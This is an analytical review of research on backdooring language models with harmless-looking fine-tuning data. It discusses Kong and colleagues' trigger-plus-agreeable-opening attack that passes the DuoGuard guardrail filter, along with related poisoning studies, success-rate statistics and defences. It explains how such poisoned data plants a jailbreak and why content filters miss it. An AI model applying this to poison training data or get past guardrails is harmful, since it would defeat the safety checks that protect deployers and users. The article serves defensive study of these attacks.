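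*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. Training then has its strongest effect around the decision instead of the first words of the reply. But overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who controlled it would have some influence over the reply. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building safety into pretraining, still calls genuinely deep alignment "an open challenge".

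### From the trigger to the harmful answer

Kong and colleagues' attack joins a new piece of training to this existing weakness. Let x be a harmful request, t the trigger, A the event that the answer opens with the benign prefix, and H the event that the answer is harmful. Then:

P(H | x, t) = P(A | x, t) × P(H | x, t, A) + P(not A | x, t) × P(H | x, t, not A)

If the model nearly always refuses when it doesn't produce the prefix, the last term is close to zero and the ASR is roughly the product of two probabilities. The opening probability, P(A | x, t), is how often the model produces the prefix when the trigger is present. The continuation probability, P(H | x, t, A), is how often a harmful answer follows the prefix.

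The attacker trains only the probability that the model opens with the prefix when the trigger is present, using harmless questions. This association must then carry over to harmful requests, where safety training pushes the model to open with a refusal instead. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the opening words more readily than any others, which may explain why the trigger can override the refusal. In one of their experiments with openly harmful data, six updates raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%.

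The probability that a harmless opening continues into a harmful answer comes from the model itself. The model must have learned enough in pretraining to write the harmful answer, tend to continue as it began, and have safety training too weak to stop it from continuing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the trigger produces the prefix 95% of the time. If a harmful answer follows the prefix 10% of the time, the attack success rate (ASR) is 9.5%. If one follows 85% of the time, the ASR is about 81%. The attacker has trained the opening equally well in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's own safety training. A defender can make the attack fail by lowering either probability far enough.

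Kong and colleagues assume an attacker who can add examples to a fine-tuning dataset but expects a guardrail classifier to check the dataset before training. They consider attackers who know the victim model's weights and attackers who don't.

### Models that agreed and then refused

The simplest version of the attack mostly failed. When Kong and colleagues trained models to respond to the trigger with only a short agreeable opening, the models produced the opening and then refused. The attack worked well only when the poisoned examples used a fuller harmless answer format. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger, as judged by GPT-4o, with unfiltered training data.

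| Model | One-word opening | Longer agreeable opening | Fuller harmless answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.50% | 6.67% | 79.17% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.83% | 16.67% | 79.17% |
| GLM-4-9B | 12.50% | 58.33% | 77.50% |
| InternLM-3-8B | 10.83% | 10.00% | 73.33% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 requests. If so, Llama-3-8B gave 15 and 8 harmful answers with the two one-word openings, and 95 with the fuller format. The difference between 15 and 8 could be chance, but the gap between those results and 95 is far too large to be. The one-word results average about 10%, the figure Tan and colleagues give for the one-word case.

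For GLM-4-9B, unlike the other three models, a somewhat longer opening, still with nothing after it, was enough to reach an attack success rate of 58.33%. This model's safety training seems to have been much less able to interrupt an answer that had begun agreeably, and testing only the other three models would have missed this.

When the attack failed, the model had not always agreed and then refused. Kong and colleagues also used a simpler test, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases. By that test, the one-word opening succeeded 80.83% of the time on GLM-4-9B, compared with 12.50% when GPT-4o judged the answers. At least two-thirds of the answers therefore contained no standard refusal phrase, yet GPT-4o did not judge them harmful. For Llama-3-8B, the share was at least a third. These answers may have been evasive, empty or off the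 subject.

Three of these four models usually recovered after the bare openings, so their safety training reached at least a little past the opening. Kong and colleagues attribute the failure of the bare openings to shallow alignment, but Qi and colleagues use that term for safety training that affects only the first few words. A model trained that way would have continued answering after an agreeable opening.

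This is also better than Llama-2-7B-Chat did in Qi and colleagues' test, where 5 prefilled tokens were enough for an ASR of 42.1%. However, Qi and colleagues prefilled the beginning of a harmful answer, while the bare openings in Kong and colleagues' experiment contained nothing about the request. Harmful text already in the response gives a model something specific to continue, while a general expression of agreement makes it easier for the model to change course.

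*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. It tested models by prefilling an agreeable opening written for each request. A new kind of safety training reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5%. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, a model of the same name and size had mostly recovered from a general opening. The two experiments used different training and test procedures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can recover from one kind of opening and still be vulnerable to another.

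The fuller format also makes it less accurate to say that the attacker trains only the opening, because the trained pattern now extends past the point where these models had been recovering. The poisoned examples still contain nothing harmful, and the harmful content still comes from the model, but the attacker's training now helps keep the answer going. The attacker therefore partly influences the continuation probability, and a model that recovers well from a short opening may not recover from a longer one.

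### Refusal examples and the limits of the evidence

One defense is to include refusals in the fine-tuning data so that customers' examples don't weaken the model's safety training. Kong and colleagues tested this by making 10% of the data harmful requests with proper refusals. With the trigger, and again without data filtering, the attack success rate judged by GPT-4o was 81.67% on Llama-3-8B, 83.33% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and 75.00% on both GLM-4-9B and InternLM-3-8B. These rates are within a few percentage points of those without the added refusals. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 3.33%.

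The added refusals probably failed because they began at the first word and appeared without the trigger, so they taught the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests, which it already did. They didn't train it to refuse after an agreeable opening. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples would be a more suitable defence, especially if the company included them in the same fine-tuning run, since Zhang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning quickly undoes the examples' effect. Kong and colleagues' experiment used ordinary refusals, so it doesn't show whether recovery examples would work.

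Adding refusals can even make an older kind of attack harder to notice. VPI, a method that uses openly harmful examples, left Llama-3-8B with an ASR of 72.50% with the trigger and 73.33% without it. Adding refusals lowered these rates to 63.33% and 0.00%. A company that adds refusals and then tests only without the trigger could wrongly conclude that it had removed the backdoor.

Kong and colleagues also tried putting examples of refusals in the prompt at inference time. The attack success rate with the trigger remained between 80% and 84% on all four models.

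The evidence comes from four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model would have more harmful knowledge to draw on, but its developer may also have trained it more thoroughly to recover. Size and commercial development alone do not stop a model from continuing harmful text. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of prefilled harmful text. That test used openly harmful text and no backdoor, so it is weak evidence of how often such a model would continue from a benign prefix.

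Kong and colleagues name two further limits. They studied only supervised fine-tuning, so it remains open whether harmless data could plant a similar backdoor through training on human preferences. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model might detect during those steps that the request is harmful, or the trigger might influence the steps as well as the answer.

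## How the attack was measured against a guardrail classifier

The main evidence that clean-label poisoning can get past a guardrail comes from experiments by Kong and colleagues. They fine-tuned the model on the full poisoned dataset and, separately, on a filtered version without the examples that DuoGuard, a guardrail classifier, scored above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then sent each fine-tuned model 120 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and counted the harmful answers.

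The requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful instructions. Kong and colleagues also used AdvBench to build the poisoned examples for the five older attacks in the comparison. This favored the older attacks, because they were tested on requests much like the ones in their training data, while the new attack's poisoned examples were ordinary harmless questions. However, Kong and colleagues tuned the new attack's trigger to be effective and left the older attacks with their usual triggers, which favored the new attack.

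### What DuoGuard measures

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, made DuoGuard from a small language model with about 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces 12 numbers. Each number stands for a category of harm, such as violent crime, hate, self-harm or sexual content, and a sigmoid turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The model card for DuoGuard gives a simple rule for combining the scores s₁ to s₁₂ of a text x:

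flag x if max(s₁, s₂, … s₁₂) > τ

The threshold τ is 0.5 in the model card's example. Kong and colleagues set it at a much stricter 0.05, so a text stays in the dataset only if it scores 0.05 or less in every category. Using the highest of the 12 category scores also increases false alarms. If each category wrongly scores 1% of harmless texts above the threshold, the filter removes 1% of the harmless data when all 12 categories err on the same texts, and 12% when no two err on the same text.

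Deng and colleagues started with about 2 million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. They wanted the classifier to work in French, Spanish and German too, but labelled safety data in those languages are scarce, so they used a second language model, the generator, to write new texts based on the existing ones while preserving each label y (harmful or harmless). The generator's reward for a new text x̃ was −log p(y | x̃), where p(y | x̃) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The reward is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. This trains the generator to write texts that the classifier mislabels, and Deng and colleagues then retrained the classifier with those texts added to the data.

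In mathematical terms this is a game in which the two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over the classifier, max over the generator: E[−log p(y | x̃)] − β·D

D is again the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. Deng and colleagues prove that if β is large enough and some technical conditions hold, the updates converge to a point where neither model can do better by changing alone. The version they ran is an approximation; for example, they had to discard generated texts that no longer seemed to fit their labels.

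All of this makes DuoGuard better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Clean-label poisoned examples are harmless text, so even a perfect DuoGuard would let them all through.

The guardrail classifier makes mistakes, but it did well for its size. The table compares its F1 scores on six English test sets with those of two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged texts that are harmful and R is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The scores are multiplied by 100.

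| Test set | DuoGuard (0.5B) | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | ShieldGemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 43.4 | 88.4 | 69.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 36.8 | 79.0 | 44.8 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 22.3 | 54.0 | 36.4 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 51.6 | 70.1 | 51.6 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 | 48.5 | 26.0 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 | 40.5 | 30.6 |
| Average | 74.9 | 45.2 | 63.4 | 43.1 |

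DuoGuard, which Kong and colleagues call the state of the art, had the best average score of these classifiers but came first on only three of the six test sets. Its training data included the training portions of two of those three, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test items, but a classifier still tends to do better on data from a source it has trained on. The much larger Llama Guard 3 beat DuoGuard on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, and on OpenAI's moderation set.

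According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *duo guard*, the classifier takes a single body of text, not a separate prompt and response. Anyone screening question-and-answer pairs in fine-tuning data must therefore either join each question to its answer or score the two separately. Scoring them separately loses the context needed to interpret an ambiguous answer.

### Results with and without the filter

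All five older attacks appear in the benchmark by Li and colleagues and put openly harmful answers into the training data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | No filter, without trigger | No filter, with trigger | DuoGuard filter, without trigger | DuoGuard filter, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 4.17% | – | 4.17% | – |
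| BadNets | 70.00% | 75.00% | 15.00% | 16.67% |
| CTBA | 72.50% | 65.00% | 5.83% | 8.33% |
| MTBA | 65.83% | 64.17% | 4.17% | 5.00% |
| Sleeper | 72.50% | 70.00% | 3.33% | 3.33% |
| VPI | 73.33% | 72.50% | 1.67% | 0.83% |
| Harmless data | 11.67% | 79.17% | 4.17% | 86.67% |

With the trigger present, filtering cut the older attacks' average attack success rate (ASR) from 69.3% to 6.8%, while the harmless-data attack's ASR rose from 79.17% to 86.67%. Without the trigger, the harmless-data attack's ASR after filtering was the same as that of a model trained on clean data, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the backdoor.

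After filtering, the BadNets model still gave harmful answers to 20 of the 120 requests with the trigger and 18 without it, compared with 5 for the model trained on clean data. Some of the harmful examples probably survived the filter and weakened the model's refusals in general. This is a reason to keep testing models after filtering, even when the attack is crude.

In the unfiltered columns, the older attacks had an ASR of 65.83% to 73.33% without the trigger, slightly higher on average than with it. These models had lost their safety training and had no working backdoor. This flaw depends on what else is in the dataset, although Kong and colleagues present it as a flaw of attacks that use harmful data.

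In Kong and colleagues' experiment with added refusals, other older attacks besides VPI also became real backdoors. On Llama-3-8B, before any filtering, the five older attacks had an average ASR of 60.7% with the trigger and 1.3% without it. A defender therefore shouldn't count on a high ASR without the trigger to reveal harmful training data.

The filter works much more reliably against the older attacks. When the added refusals were combined with the DuoGuard filter, none of the five older attacks exceeded 2.5% with the trigger on Llama-3-8B, while the harmless-data attack still reached 67.50%.

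### Why the filter missed the harmless examples

DuoGuard scores each example on its content. Examples from the older attacks pair a harmful request with an answer that complies, so a competent classifier will usually give them a high score in at least one category. The harmless-data examples contain nothing to flag, so a low score is correct.

"Evasion" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what happened, because there was no harmful text to disguise when the classifier ran. The harmful text appeared later, in the finished model's answers to harmful requests with the trigger.

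The trigger and the shared opening of the answers set the poisoned examples apart. DuoGuard scores one example at a time, so it can't detect that many answers begin alike. It might have flagged the trigger, because one of its 12 categories is jailbreak prompts, and a strange string in a question could resemble one. If it did, it didn't remove enough examples to stop the attack.

A better classifier of the same type wouldn't help much. Training it on more varied harmful text would improve its F1 scores and help it catch more of the BadNets examples, but it would still pass the clean-label examples because they are harmless.

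### What 120 requests can show

An ASR of 86.67% is 104 harmful answers out of 120. If p is the measured rate and n the number of requests, the standard error is:

√[p(1 − p) / n] = √[0.867 × 0.133 / 120] ≈ 0.031

The filtered model's rate of about 86.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%. The unfiltered model's rate of 79.17%, or 95 out of 120, has an interval of about 71% to 86%. Both intervals were calculated by the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The difference between the two rates is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +17, so the apparent rise after filtering may be noise.

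That calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models presumably received the same 120 requests. A paired test would be better, but it requires the number of requests that changed outcome, which the totals don't determine. At one extreme, nine requests could have gone from failure to success and none the other way. If filtering made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. At the other extreme, 25 could have gone from failure to success and 16 the other way, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time.

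The other three models don't settle the matter.

| Model | Harmful answers, no filter | Harmful answers, DuoGuard filter | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95 of 120 | 104 of 120 | +7.50 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95 of 120 | 102 of 120 | +5.83 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 93 of 120 | 83 of 120 | −8.33 points |
| InternLM-3-8B | 86 of 120 | 97 of 120 | +9.17 points |

The rate rose on three of the four models and fell on one. The total across all four went from 369 to 386 out of 480, which could also be due to chance. With refusals added to the data, the ASR with the trigger on Llama-3-8B fell after filtering instead of rising, from 81.67% to 67.50%. On Qwen-2.5-7B it barely changed, from 83.33% to 82.50%.

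A strict filter could plausibly strengthen the attack by mistakenly removing some clean examples and leaving the poisoned ones, which would then make up a larger share of the remaining data. The results don't show whether this happened. The safe reading is that filtering with DuoGuard left the attack about as strong as before, and these numbers aren't good evidence that a filter strengthens it.

The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs. They describe only how one finished model's ASR might change with a different sample of requests. Fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order gives a slightly different model, whose ASR could be several points higher or lower. Measuring that variation would require repeated training runs.

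A tester would need about 390 requests per model, most of AdvBench, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7.5 points between two rates of this size, if the two sets of answers were independent. The most important difference needs far fewer. After filtering, the harmless-data attack produced 104 harmful answers and the best of the older attacks produced 20, a gap too wide to be reasonably explained by sampling error.

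### Two judges that disagree

Kong and colleagues scored every answer in two ways. The rule-based judge, the phrase test, counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 10 for clarity, detail and accuracy. A refusal or an irrelevant answer should get a 1, and only an answer that fully violates the guidelines and completes the task should get a 10.

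The two judges can differ widely because the rule-based one counts evasions and nonsense as successful attacks. For one weak variant of the attack, in which the trigger produced only a one-word opening, the rule-based ASR on Llama-3-8B was 45.83% (55 of 120 answers contained no standard refusal phrase) and the GPT-4o ASR was 12.50% (15 answers were judged harmful). At least 40 answers therefore counted as successes under the rule-based test even though GPT-4o did not judge them harmful.

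Kong and colleagues found an extreme gap between the rule-based and GPT-4o attack success rates (ASR) when they tried a tuned trigger on models that had no backdoor. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the answers were often incoherent, and the rule-based ASR was high while the GPT-4o ASR was low.

The gap is smaller for the full attack but still matters. On Llama-3-8B with filtered data, the rule-based judge gave 100% and GPT-4o gave 86.67%, so the 100% figure alone would give readers too high an opinion of the attack. On GLM-4-9B the figures were 92.50% and 69.17%, so at least 28 answers contained no refusal phrase but did not count as harmful.

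Phrase matching can also miss harmful answers. In the unfiltered test of the harmless-data attack on Llama-3-8B without the trigger, the phrase test counted 13 successes and GPT-4o counted 14. GPT-4o must therefore have counted at least one answer that contained a refusal phrase. Such an answer might apologise and then comply.

GPT-4o is the better of the two judges, but its verdicts also need checking. Kong and colleagues' appendix prints one example answer from each model. Llama-3-8B's answer to a request about explosives sounds compliant and is laid out like real instructions, but it describes little more than the harmless fizzing of vinegar and baking soda. If GPT-4o counted answers like this as successes, the ASR measures willingness to comply better than it measures danger.

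People could check the judge by labelling a random sample of its verdicts. Let h be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Then:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose h is 95% and f is 5%. A measured ASR of 86.67% then corresponds to a true rate of about 91%, while a measured rate of 4.17% gives a number below zero, so the judge's mistakes alone could account for it. Errors of this size matter little for high rates but much more for the small rates without a trigger, which support the claim that the attack is hard to notice. The difference between 1.67% and 4.17% is too small to interpret safely.

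### Differences between the versions of the paper

Kong and colleagues first released the paper under the title *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* and later revised it. The main results for Llama-3-8B are the same in both versions, but some less prominent figures changed. For example, the rule-based ASR of MTBA on InternLM-3-8B after filtering changed from 20.00% to 9.17% without the trigger, and from 14.17% to 6.67% with it. The GPT-4o figures for the same attack stayed at 5.00%.

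At least one revision corrected an impossible number. The earlier version reports an ASR of 85.33% for BadNets on InternLM-3-8B, but 102 successes out of 120 make 85.00% and 103 make 85.83%, and the later version has 85.00%. The later version still has an apparent error in its results for added refusals, probably because somebody copied the wrong pair of numbers. After filtering, BadNets has GPT-4o rates of 15.00% and 16.67% on Qwen-2.5-7B, the same as for Llama-3-8B in the main comparison, although the phrase test gives only 5.83% for both.

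The InternLM-3-8B figure for the harmless-data attack without filtering is 71.67% in the main comparison and 73.33% in the experiment on shorter openings, a difference of two answers. None of these discrepancies changes the conclusion about filtering, but they suggest that the second decimal place, and often the last whole digit, is not meaningful.

### What a full test would report

The most direct measure of a filter is the share of poisoned examples it flags. The attack success rate (ASR) after filtering is only indirect evidence. A high ASR shows that enough poisoned examples survived to plant the backdoor, but it could be much the same whether the filter caught a third of them or none. The difference matters to a defender because even a few flagged examples would give a human reviewer something to investigate. A count of zero should also be reported with a confidence interval, because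 if a filter flags none of 100 poisoned examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The share of poisoned examples that DuoGuard flags means little without the share of clean examples it flags. If it removes 4% of each, for example, it isn't distinguishing poisoned examples from clean ones. With a threshold of 0.05 and 12 categories, the false-alarm rate could be considerable, particularly for legal or medical data, since one category is "specialized advice". If so, a service that rejects a customer's whole file when any example is flagged would turn away many honest customers.

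In the earlier version, the ASR after training on clean data is identical in the filtered and unfiltered columns for all four models and both judges. Separate training runs on different data would be unlikely to match so exactly. Either DuoGuard removed nothing from the clean set, which would be useful to state, or the same model appears in both columns. In the second case, there is no measurement of how filtering affects a model that hasn't been attacked.

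A strict filter that scores the question may remove refusal examples along with the attacker's examples, because each refusal example contains a harmful request. A company that adds refusals to protect its models should add them after the filter has run.

A full test would also send the trigger to the model trained on clean data, but the main comparison omits that result. A trigger tuned to encourage agreement can have some effect without any poisoning, as Kong and colleagues found when they tried one on models without the backdoor. The trigger worked better when combined with poisoned data, so the fine-tuning clearly contributed. But the backdoor's own contribution to an 86.67% ASR is the difference between that rate and the clean model's rate with the trigger, so a tester should report both.

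Kong and colleagues' abstract refers to "guardrail models" in the plural, but the filtering results come from DuoGuard. Testing several other classifiers would show how far the finding extends. Llama Guard 3 has different strengths, and a classifier that evaluates the question and answer together might flag an answer whose tone doesn't suit its question. Most likely, all of them would pass the harmless examples for the same reason DuoGuard did. That would be easy to confirm and would strengthen the finding.

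The later version's appendices add two other checks, one on the proportion of poisoned examples and one on five benchmarks of general ability. The benchmarks help show whether a customer would notice that something was wrong with the model, but they don't measure how well a guardrail works.

DuoGuard screened only the training data, the one part of this attack that contains no harmful text. It did not score the 120 harmful requests with the trigger attached, or the 120 answers. Deng and colleagues measured its speed at 16.47 milliseconds per input, so scoring all 240 texts would have taken about four seconds.

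## One-word replies and the number of poisoned examples

In their main experiments, Kong and colleagues used 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 500. They also tried smaller shares, down to 1%, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the share. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so a larger share always meant more poisoned examples, and the results can't show whether the share or the number matters. This affects how a company should defend itself, because adding clean data weakens the attack if the share matters but does little if the number does.

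Tan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size separately. They used a very simple version of the attack, in which the whole answer to each poisoned prompt was one agreeable word.

### Three models and 100 refused requests

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. The GPT-3.5 datasets had 1,000 or 2,500 examples, with up to 400 poisoned. They ran each Llama configuration three times and reported the median.

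Each Llama test used 100 harmful requests that the original model had refused, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The original model's ASR on these requests is therefore zero, and most of the harmful answers after fine-tuning must be due to the fine-tuning. A few could be due to chance, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. GPT-3.5 was tested on its own set of refused requests, so its tests and Llama's were not identical.

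In all three models and at every dataset size, the share of answers to triggered prompts that began with the agreeable word rose steeply between about 20 and 50 poisoned examples, then stayed close to 100%. The Llama models' ASR levelled off at roughly the same number of poisoned examples, with harmful answers in about 60% to 80% of cases. That was about five times the rate without the trigger, which stayed below 15% for the smaller model. GPT-3.5's ASR was close to zero because it produced only the agreeable word.

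Tan and colleagues tried several trigger words, both common and rare, and found no clear difference in the ASR. A defender who searches the data only for unusual words could therefore miss the attack. Models trained on few poisoned examples sometimes gave the agreeable reply without the trigger, but this had mostly stopped by 100 examples.

### Measured values for the opening and the continuation

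These results show how often the trigger produces the opening and how often a harmful answer follows it. Together, these two probabilities determine the ASR. When the trigger almost always produces the opening, the ASR is close to the second probability.

Suppose 98 of 100 answers begin with the agreeable word and 70 of the 100 are harmful. If the other 2 answers are both harmful, then 68 of the 98 are harmful, or 69%. If neither is, then 70 of the 98 are harmful, or 71%. The continuation probability is therefore between 69% and 71%. With fewer poisoned examples, the same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful. If only 50 answers begin with the word and 40 of the 100 are harmful, the continuation probability could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

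| Model and training data | Opening probability | Continuation probability | ASR with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful prompts | Near 100% | About 60–80% | About 60–80% |
| Llama-1B, harmless prompts only | Near 100% | About 20% | About 20% |
| GPT-3.5, harmful prompts | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The opening probability is the same in every row, so the differences in ASR come from the continuation. The continuation also varied more between training runs, so the ASR measured on a single trained model could be misleading even if the opening appears every time.

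The trigger made GPT-3.5 give the one-word reply but did not jailbreak it. With the 1,000-example dataset, the model gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests without the trigger and almost none with it. The rate fell because the trigger replaced the occasional harmful answer with a single harmless word.

### Harmless answers to harmful requests

Tan and colleagues stress that their training data contain no harmful outputs, but in the main experiment every poisoned prompt was a harmful request. The dataset also contained an equal number of other harmful requests with ordinary refusals. A dataset of 1,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones therefore had 100 harmful requests, or one in every ten examples. They also describe the poisoned share as below 1%, which is true of 50 examples in 10,000 (0.5%) but not of 50 in 1,000 (5%).

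No guardrail classifier was run over the data. A classifier given only the answers would have flagged nothing, but one given the prompts would probably have flagged many of them, including those paired with proper refusals.

Tan and colleagues then removed every harmful prompt from the data and retrained the models. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it. If this test also used 100 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 29% and 2% to 11%, so the trigger very probably had a real effect. GPT-3.5's rate stayed near zero. The opening still appeared almost every time, but only after about 150 poisoned examples instead of 50.

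The harmful prompts evidently accounted for much of the attack's effect in the main experiment, even though the trained answers were only one word long. A plausible reason is that those examples showed the model directly that harmful requests with the trigger do not get a refusal, which harmless questions cannot show.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it removed both the harmful prompts with the trigger and the refusals without it. The refusals may have mattered too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor when they closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. In one experiment, they tried to transmit the trait of answering in German. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did so. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time with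 the trigger and never without it.

Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can't learn from that data which of them predicts the trait. Clean examples of the same task show that the trigger does. The refusals in the main experiment of Tan and colleagues could have had the same effect, because they give a different answer to similar requests without the trigger.

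Kong and colleagues' weaker variants are a second test of wholly harmless data. The table compares them with the fuller attack and with Tan and colleagues' results, all without a filter on the training data.

| Experiment | Poisoned prompts | Poisoned answers | ASR without trigger | ASR with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan et al., smaller Llama | Harmful | One agreeable word | Below 15% | Up to about 80% |
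| Tan et al., smaller Llama | Harmless | One agreeable word | About 5% | About 20% |
| Kong et al., one-word opening, four models | Harmless | Harmless | 1.70–4.17% | 5.83–12.50% |
| Kong et al., fuller format, four models | Harmless | Harmless | 2.50–11.67% | 73.33–79.17% |

The one-word opening has only a small effect on each of Kong and colleagues' four models. Together, the models gave about 50 harmful answers to 480 requests with the trigger and 13 without it. This fourfold increase is too large to be chance and is about the same as Tan and colleagues found. Both papers therefore show that entirely harmless examples with a minimal opening can plant a real but weak jailbreak backdoor. Their exact rates differ, as expected given the different models, triggers and length of training.

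The high success rates required more than one-word replies. Tan and colleagues used harmful prompts, which a classifier can screen for. Kong and colleagues used a fuller answer format, which kept both the prompts and the answers harmless. Only Kong and colleagues' experiments therefore support the claim that wholly harmless data can plant a strong jailbreak backdoor, and Tan and colleagues' figure of 80% should not count as a second confirmation.

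### Why GPT-3.5 stopped after one word

Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 stopped because its more extensive safety training taught it to separate agreeing from providing harmful content. They propose using the attack to test how robust a model's safety training is.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 learned the poisoned examples exactly, so it said the word and stopped, whatever the request. Every poisoned answer was one word long, and supervised fine-tuning normally teaches a model when to end an answer as well as what to put in it. On this view, the Llama models' behaviour needs explaining, because they kept writing after the one word they were trained to give.

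The models may have learned the one-word reply better than they learned when to stop. Tan and colleagues chose the training settings for Llama, while OpenAI's service set them automatically for GPT-3.5, so the difference between the two could come from the training procedure. For example, if fine-tuning code leaves out the marker that ends an answer, a model can learn the reply without learning to stop after it.

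Other evidence also counts against the safety explanation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on openly harmful answers and produced a jailbreak backdoor. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama-3.1-8B, but this may not reflect stronger safety training. Souly and colleagues could not determine the reason, and they list the fine-tuning method, its settings and the size of the model as possibilities. They had also used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 to write the harmful answers for their training data, so its safety training did not reliably prevent harmful output.

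Sending the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 harmless questions with the trigger would help to separate the two explanations. If it gave the one-word reply to those as well, it would be imitating its training examples. If it agreed and then answered them in full, but still stopped after agreeing to the harmful ones, that would be good evidence for the safety explanation. Tan and colleagues tested only harmful requests.

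Until someone runs such a test, the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence that thorough safety training protects a model from this attack. A model that copies a one-word answer exactly might also copy a longer one, and Kong and colleagues' fuller format continued past one word.

GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. No one appears to have published a replication of the one-word experiment on a newer commercial model, and Tan and colleagues list other model families, larger models and other kinds of safety training as future work. Researchers have studied poisoning in newer open-weight models, but they trained those models to show different behaviours.

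### Number and share

Tan and colleagues' threshold of about 50 examples stayed roughly the same when the dataset grew tenfold. Souly and colleagues had reported the same pattern a month earlier on a much larger scale. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

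The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than 20-fold with little effect on the result.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the attack by Tan and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using openly harmful answers, and increased the rest of the data from about 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the share. In the formula they fitted to these results, the number needed for a given ASR grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, n. Going from n₁ to n₂ examples adds about:

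log(log n₂ / log n₁) / 0.151

For an increase from 1,000 to 100,000, this is log(5/3) / 0.151, or between three and four extra poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the exact figure means little, but a hundredfold increase in clean data gave almost no protection.

A rough explanation is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. In one set of their experiments, each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same update, as we would expect if this is right.

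In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyze a very simple classifier mathematically. They measure a trigger's strength by how far it shifts the input. If π is the poisoned share of the data, the strength needed for a successful attack is proportional to π^(−1/2) in a model that can't learn new features and to π^(−1/4) in one that can. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the attack needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first model and about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

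This helps to explain why a small share of poisoned examples can be enough, but not why the number needed would stay constant. If that number stays fixed while the dataset grows, the share falls, and both formulas then require a stronger trigger, which Souly and colleagues did not need. The analysis also covers a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, with wrong labels on the poisoned ones, which is very different from a chat model trained on harmless answers.

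### Why there is no universal threshold

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant when only the amount of unrelated clean data changes, but other factors can change it a great deal. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. A hundredfold increase in clean data has a much smaller effect under their formula.

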